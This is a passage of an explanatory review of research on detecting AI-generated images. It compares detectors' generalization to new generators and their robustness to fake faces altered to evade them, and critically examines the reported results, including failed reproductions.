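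Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 8 billion parameters and is a much newer base model, so the high score on its LoRAs is surprising. The choice of LoRAs may have made the task easier. They include anime, pixel art, Chinese line art and a red-light effect, and only one of the eight is described as photorealistic. A detector could separate many such images from ordinary web pictures by their style. ALBarqawi and colleagues describe the training fakes as Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in the slides for their conference talk. According to the paper, the fakes came from Realistic Vision 1.4, which, like the 16 original test generators, is based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training and test images are therefore closer than the slides imply.

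ViGText's false-alarm rate is uncertain for the same reason as DCT's. Its precision was 99.8% on the original test set, or about 2 false alarms per 1,000 real images, but 96% on the original LoRAs, or about 41 per 1,000. If 1% of images were fake, about 83% of the images it flagged would be fake at the lower false-alarm rate and about 20% at the higher one.

It is also unclear how much the written explanations help. As a control, ALBarqawi and colleagues gave the same explanations to DE-FAKE in place of captions. DE-FAKE reached 90.0% accuracy, slightly below the 92.45% it had with captions, while ViGText reached 99.25%. They conclude that the graph makes better use of the text than joining text and image features does. But ViGText also has a different image network, frequency features and separate patches, and they report no results for it without the text. The patches clearly matter, since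 the F1 score on the original LoRAs rose from 95.19% with a 3 × 3 grid to 99.18% with a 5 × 5 grid. ViGText may do well mainly because it examines small areas closely, which needs no language model.

Leaving out the text would also reduce the computation needed to run the detector. ALBarqawi and colleagues report 1.755 seconds per image, compared with 1.650 for UnivCLIP. They say this time includes preprocessing, graph construction and classification, but don't make clear whether it includes writing the explanations. A language model with 7 billion parameters would need far more than the extra tenth of a second to write several sentences on their graphics card, which has 8 GB of memory. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes up about 14 GB.

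### Training on thousands of generators

ViGText learned from the output of a single generator, whereas Park and Owens collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, many of them user-made versions of Stable Diffusion. This largely meets Abdullah and colleagues' call for larger, more varied datasets. Park and Owens' best detector reached 89.2% accuracy on images from 21 generators not represented in its training data, including 11 commercial ones such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.

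In one experiment, detectors were trained on a fixed number of images drawn from between 3 and 3,333 latent diffusion models. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of models, then began to level off beyond about 1,000. Varying the generators' designs improved accuracy more efficiently. Training on 19 hand-picked generators, including GANs and other types, worked about as well as training on thousands of latent diffusion models with more than twice as many images. Training on both sets worked better still.

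They also found that CNNs performed about as well as transformers, the type of network in UnivCLIP. This is further evidence that the CNN detectors in the 2024 study did poorly largely because of their training data. Retraining a whole pretrained network consistently worked better than UnivCLIP's approach of freezing the network and training only a final layer.

Adding more generators does not always help, though. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) describes an experiment with a CLIP-based detector trained on two, three or four generators. With more GANs in the training set, the detector recognized GAN images better but diffusion images much worse, apparently because it learned the GANs' shared style too thoroughly. This suggests that a small training set should mix different types of generators. It does not contradict the result of Park and Owens, who used far more generators and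 retrained the whole network.

Another option is to choose training images more carefully. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, argue that large datasets still miss many of the images a generator can produce, because ordinary sampling rarely reaches them. Their method makes small changes inside the generator to find images the detector gets wrong, then trains the detector on those images. They report better results on unseen generators across several benchmarks.

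### Newer generators and foundation models

The commercial generators in Park and Owens's test date from 2024 or earlier. ViGText did well on somewhat newer ones, with 99.49% accuracy on images from OpenAI's Image-1 and 96.98% on images from Google's Gemini 2.5. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested existing detectors on even newer models, OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2. The images include new pictures, reconstructions of a reference image and local edits, and the detectors did worse on them than on older test sets.

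Better foundation models may recover some of the performance that detectors lose on newer generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) compared several pretrained networks under the same conditions. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, generalized better than networks trained with text, as CLIP was. This fits the earlier observation that CLIP's features mostly describe what a picture shows. The researchers then briefly adapted DINOv3 with LoRA, stopping when it did best on a separate set of images.

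The resulting detector, FOX, averaged an AUC of 97.4 on 14 generators it was not trained on. AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing would score 50. It does not depend on the detector's cutoff between real and fake, so it does not measure how many false alarms a user would get. FOX can also explain its decisions in writing, but unlike ViGText, it classifies the image first, and the text cannot change the result. Its results show that a detector can generalize well without using written explanations as evidence.

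Abdullah and colleagues' 2024 proposal to test other ways of customizing a generator has received less attention than their others. They suggested DreamBooth, which trains the generator on a particular subject using a few pictures; ControlNet, which lets users guide the composition with an extra input such as a sketch; and several LoRAs merged into one model. ALBarqawi and colleagues added only single LoRAs, because fully fine-tuning a model as large as Stable Diffusion 3.5 was too expensive. Park and Owens's collection covers a range of customization methods, but they do not break down their results by method, so it remains unclear which are hardest to detect.

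## How well do detectors withstand images altered to deceive them?

In a separate experiment, Abdullah and colleagues altered the content of fake faces, without adding noise, so that detectors took them for real. They tested the eight detectors on three sets of 1,000 altered faces, named after the foundation models EfficientNet, ViT and CLIP-ResNet. The altered faces came from StyleGAN2, and they had trained every detector on fakes from that generator, so an unfamiliar generator cannot explain the failures.

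### Which detectors held up

All eight detectors lost recall on all three sets, and the CLIP-ResNet set was the hardest for each. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Detector | Original recall (%) | Smallest loss, ΔR (%) | Largest loss, ΔR (%) | Recall on the hardest set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 99.6 | 53.41 | 88.35 | 11.6 |
| DE-FAKE | 78.8 | 75.76 | 80.04 | 15.7 |
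| MesoNet | 99.5 | 34.67 | 76.08 | 23.8 |
| Resynthesis | 98.7 | 37.39 | 73.96 | 25.7 |
| CNN-F | 97.1 | 32.23 | 70.85 | 28.3 |
| Gram-Net | 99.6 | 36.04 | 47.20 | 52.6 |
| Patch-Forensics | 91.3 | 13.47 | 40.96 | 53.9 |
| UnivCLIP | 92.2 | 4.56 | 12.47 | 80.7 |

UnivCLIP did best by a wide margin. It was also more likely than some of the others to call an image fake. On the original face test, its precision corresponds to about 61 false alarms per 1,000 real faces, compared with almost none for DCT and Gram-Net. That tendency would help it catch altered fakes, but it can't be the main reason for its lead, because Patch-Forensics raised about 82 false alarms per 1,000 and still lost far more recall.

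Detectors may miss some of the altered images because the content changed, regardless of any attempt to deceive them. To check image quality, Abdullah and colleagues made comparison faces with the same kinds of visible change but without trying to fool a detector. If a detector also misses many of these, the change of content explains part of its failure, but the paper doesn't report how many the detectors caught.

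The altered faces matched their intended content about as well as the comparison faces did. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) between the altered and comparison faces was 0.005 for the ViT set, 0.007 for the EfficientNet set and 0.017 for the CLIP-ResNet set. The CLIP-ResNet set was the hardest and, by this measure, also differed most from ordinary fakes. The researchers considered all three values close to zero, but they had cited 0.017, among other values, as a sign of poor quality in UnivCLIP's original data, where they were comparing fakes with real images. The study included no human viewers, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the difference.

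### Why the frequency features failed

DCT lost the most recall on the altered images, although it had lost the least on customized generators. To find out why, Abdullah and colleagues repeated their analysis of average frequency features. Ordinary StyleGAN2 faces had clear traces in their spectrum, but the altered faces had no obvious traces, and their average spectrum resembled that of real photographs. The researchers found this striking because their method did not target frequencies.

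DCT is especially vulnerable to such a change because it has no other evidence to use. UnivCLIP's features come from a model that learned from 400 million captioned images, and a change that hides one kind of trace may leave many of those features unchanged. This is an inference from the results, since the study did not analyze CLIP's features in the same way.

DE-FAKE also uses CLIP, but it lost at least three-quarters of its recall on every set. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that its use of captions was the cause and concluded that a detector should use only image features. They did not test DE-FAKE without its captions, and a later attempt to reproduce its results, discussed below, casts doubt on their explanation.

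### The reviewers' objection

The conference's program committee objected, in a review published with the paper, that the evaluation could be biased because the researchers tested generalization on Stable Diffusion images but tested resistance to deception on StyleGAN2 faces.

Abdullah and colleagues replied that only Stable Diffusion had many user-made variants, so they could not have studied customization with the face generator. They accepted that a related method would work on Stable Diffusion and could close the other half of the gap, but left that for later research.

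The objection matters most for the claim that DCT is the best detector in one situation and the worst in the other. Each ranking is fair within its own experiment, since all the detectors were tested on the same images. But the two DCT detectors were trained separately and probably relied on different traces. Those in Stable Diffusion images seem to come from its decoder, a component StyleGAN2 lacks. Altering a Stable Diffusion image might leave its traces intact, in which case DCT would do much better than it did on faces. The results therefore don't establish that frequency features help a detector generalize at the expense of its resistance to altered images. The same caution applies to UnivCLIP, whose good result here comes from faces alone.

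### A detector built on a stronger foundation model

UnivCLIP's result suggested that a better foundation model might help further. Abdullah and colleagues built a similar detector, UnivConv2B, on an openly available model trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs, five times as many as UnivCLIP's. UnivConv2B lost only 0.10% of its recall on two of the sets and 0.41% on the third. Its recall on ordinary faces was 97.6% and its precision 97.9%, so it also raised fewer false alarms than UnivCLIP, roughly 21 per 1,000 real faces.

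Abdullah and colleagues credit the larger training collection, but the two detectors also differ in other ways. UnivCLIP's foundation model and CLIP-ResNet both belong to OpenAI's CLIP family, which may have made the CLIP-ResNet set harder for UnivCLIP. UnivConv2B's network has a different design and was trained on different data. Separating these effects would require several models of the same design trained on collections of different sizes.

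A more serious gap is that UnivConv2B was never tested against an attacker with an equally strong foundation model. The researchers wanted to run this test but couldn't because two pieces of software required incompatible versions of a programming library. They acknowledged that the outcome might depend on which side has the better model. Viswanath's slides likewise say that the defender has the advantage with a model trained on more data than the attacker's, but that as public models improve, it is "unclear who will have the upper hand" unless researchers develop more robust detectors.

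Later work supports the choice of a stronger model, at least against accidental damage. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images generally improved with the size of the foundation model, and held up when processing removed fine detail. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested older and newer foundation models under blur and compression, with the same simple linear classifier on top. The newer ones stayed steady while the older ones became erratic, so the difference in robustness came from the foundation models. Neither study tested images altered to escape detection. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026) did, and found current detectors vulnerable under realistic conditions.

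### Adversarial training

The other remedy was adversarial training, which retrains a detector on altered fakes so it learns to catch them. Abdullah and colleagues tried it on the three detectors that had held up best, using 5,000 images, half of them real. They then updated the attacker's side with the same altered fakes and tested the detectors on 1,000 new images.

| Detector | Loss before retraining, ΔR (%) | Loss after retraining, ΔR (%) |
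|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 47.20 | 3.43 |
| Patch-Forensics | 40.96 | 15.57 |
| UnivCLIP | 12.47 | 1.12 |

The gains from adversarial training are large, and they are more convincing because the attacker had adapted too. But both sides had trained on the same altered fakes, so the new images may have resembled the detectors' training images. A real defender would first have to collect such fakes, and an attacker could switch to a different approach in the meantime. Abdullah and colleagues call adversarial training an immediate measure but warn against treating it as robust.

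Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues don't report how often the retrained detectors flagged ordinary real photographs as fake, or whether they still caught ordinary fakes. They also didn't retrain DCT or the four other detectors with the heaviest losses, so it is unknown whether retraining could restore a detector that had failed almost completely.

### Two results that others could not reproduce

The most thorough independent check comes from Shahjahan and colleagues at Concordia University, in a paper published in June 2026 and accepted at the USENIX Security conference. They reran five of the eight detectors on the altered faces. Their results for DCT, CNN-F and Resynthesis were within 3% of the published ones, and they attribute the remaining gap to differences in software versions. Their results for DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics were very different from those published.

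| Test set | DE-FAKE, 2024 study (ΔR, %) | DE-FAKE, rerun (ΔR, %) | Patch-Forensics, 2024 study (ΔR, %) | Patch-Forensics, rerun (ΔR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 75.76 | 26.90 | 28.37 | 43.43 |
| ViT | 78.43 | 28.57 | 13.47 | 34.05 |
| CLIP-ResNet | 80.04 | 40.49 | 40.96 | 72.76 |

Shahjahan and colleagues contacted the original team but had not resolved the discrepancy when they submitted their paper. Such mismatches are common in this field. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) reviewed seven papers on detectors and found that, for four of them, other people's results had differed from the published ones. Discussion with the original researchers explained or resolved three of these discrepancies. One arose because people had prepared the images differently.

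The 2024 figures for DE-FAKE were already odd because it flagged a smaller share of the altered fakes as fake (16% to 19%) than of the real photographs in the original face test (about 27%). A successful alteration could in principle have this effect, but so could a mismatch in captions or image processing between the two tests.

If the rerun is right, DE-FAKE moves from second worst to second best on the hardest set, behind UnivCLIP. Those are the two detectors that use foundation-model features, so the result would strengthen the broader claim that such features resist alteration. It would also remove most of the weakness attributed to DE-FAKE's use of captions. DE-FAKE would still lose about three times as much recall as UnivCLIP on that set, so captions may do some harm. Patch-Forensics would drop from second best to the weaker group, and its result after adversarial training would also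 need checking.

### Newer detectors on the same images

Shahjahan and colleagues also tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 and found that six performed very badly, some with accuracy of 50% or less. They took this as confirmation that recent detectors remain vulnerable to altered images.

However, they used the published versions without retraining them, so some of the detectors may never have learned to recognize StyleGAN2 faces. *FIRE* (2024), for example, describes a detector built for diffusion models, which looks for detail that those models struggle to reconstruct. A score near 50% on GAN faces would be little evidence of how well it resists deception.

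D3 was the best of the seven. Yang, Qian and colleagues (*D3*, 2024) cut a copy of each image into patches and shuffled them, then trained a classifier on CLIP's features for both versions. Shuffling destroys the overall scene but preserves local detail, so comparing the two versions helps the detector find flaws that many generators share. They trained it on images from eight generators and reported 86.7% accuracy on images from twelve others.

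D3's accuracy on the three sets of altered faces was between 78.8% and 85.9%, compared with about 81% to 82% on ordinary StyleGAN2 faces and photographs. Alteration therefore made little difference to D3, and its errors came mostly from the faces themselves rather than the changes made to them. The Concordia paper describes all of these scores as degradation, which makes it hard to tell the effect of an unfamiliar generator from the effect of a deceptive image.

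### Looking for rare frequency spikes

Shahjahan and colleagues then tried to improve the detectors without training them on altered images. They reasoned that alteration may make an image's average frequency pattern look real while leaving a few extreme values behind. To capture these, they measured how the values are distributed: their mean, their variance, their skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and their kurtosis (how much of it lies in extreme values). For a value X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the kurtosis is

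K = E[((X − μ) / σ)⁴],

where E denotes the average. It equals 3 for a normal distribution. Because of the fourth power, a few large values affect it far more than they affect the variance. Suppose that one value in a thousand comes from a distribution ten times as wide as the rest. The variance rises by only about 10%, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 27. A spike that barely shows in an averaged spectrum can therefore stand out clearly in this measure.

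In one test by Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues, high-frequency values from real images had an average kurtosis of 3.17, compared with 22.4 for fakes. These averages include only images that their modified version of Resynthesis had classified correctly, which probably exaggerates the difference.

They added these statistics to five older detectors, made some other changes and retrained the detectors on ordinary faces from the 2024 study. The table shows the losses on the CLIP-ResNet set. For DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics, the "before" figures come from the Concordia rerun.

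| Detector | Loss before, ΔR (%) | Loss after, ΔR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCT | 88.35 | 9.80 |
| DE-FAKE | 40.49 | 11.63 |
| CNN-F | 70.85 | 15.03 |
| Resynthesis | 73.96 | 24.93 |
| Patch-Forensics | 72.76 | 58.60 |

This is the best evidence for the method, because the detectors were trained on the same kind of faces before and after the change. All five also improved on the other two sets. The paper's headline claim that the method reduces recall loss by up to 88.9% comes from DCT's result. On the EfficientNet set, the improved DCT still had a recall loss of 27.81%.

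The comparison covers only recall loss, so it is unclear whether the improvement came with more false alarms. The kurtosis figures, which cover 741 real images that the modified Resynthesis had labeled correctly, are a worrying hint that it did. If the test included 1,000 real images, as the original face test did, the detector wrongly flagged 259 of them, compared with about 12 for the 2024 version. An error rate that high would make the detector of little use, but Shahjahan and colleagues don't give the size of the test, so this is only a possibility.

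### The 97% result

The paper's headline result for D3 is that accuracy "under attack" rises from 81.9% to 97.15%. The modified detector adds noise residuals and the new statistics to D3's two views of each image.

| Test images | Original D3, accuracy (%) | Modified D3, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Surrogate StyleCLIP" set | 81.9 | 97.15 |
| EfficientNet set | 85.9 | 94.80 |
| ViT set | 81.3 | 92.85 |
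| CLIP-ResNet set | 78.8 | 91.20 |
| Altered faces made after adversarial training | 75.2 | 92.30 |

The headline figures come from the first row, and that set apparently contains no altered images. Abdullah and colleagues describe it as ordinary photographs and ordinary StyleGAN2 faces, which they had used to train surrogate classifiers, their stand-ins for the detectors under test. On altered images, the modified D3 scored between 91.20% and 94.80%, still well above the original D3.

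The comparison also favors the modified version. Shahjahan and colleagues trained it on 36,000 images that included StyleGAN2 faces from the 2024 study, while the original D3 was trained on images from other generators. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on those faces. Relative to its own score on ordinary images, the modified detector lost more accuracy than the original did on three of the four altered sets.

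One result suggests that familiarity with the training faces is not the whole explanation. When the researchers used only the mean, or only statistics up to variance or skewness, accuracy on the ordinary set was between 79.0% and 85.3%. Adding kurtosis raised it to 97.15%. But this inference assumes that all these versions trained on the same faces, and 79% would be surprisingly low for a detector trained on StyleGAN2 faces, when most of the older detectors exceeded 90% after retraining. Retraining the original D3 on the same 36,000 images would settle whether familiarity is enough to explain the result.

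### Using altered images as a benchmark

Abdullah and colleagues proposed their method as a standard test for new detectors because developers had no established way to check whether detectors resist deception. They also called for better adversarial training and for detectors that make fuller use of strong foundation models. Other groups have used the benchmark, including ALBarqawi and colleagues, who report that ViGText's recall on the altered faces was 11.1% higher than that of competing detectors.

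Both later groups reused the images published in 2024. This makes results easy to compare, but it tests a new detector only against alterations aimed at older ones. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues made new fakes to target their kurtosis measure, and the improved DCT detector lost about 30% of its recall, roughly three times its loss on the published CLIP-ResNet set. They also tested their modified D3 on RAID, a separate collection of about 72,000 images altered with added noise. The modification raised D3's average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, only from 0.857 to 0.8725.
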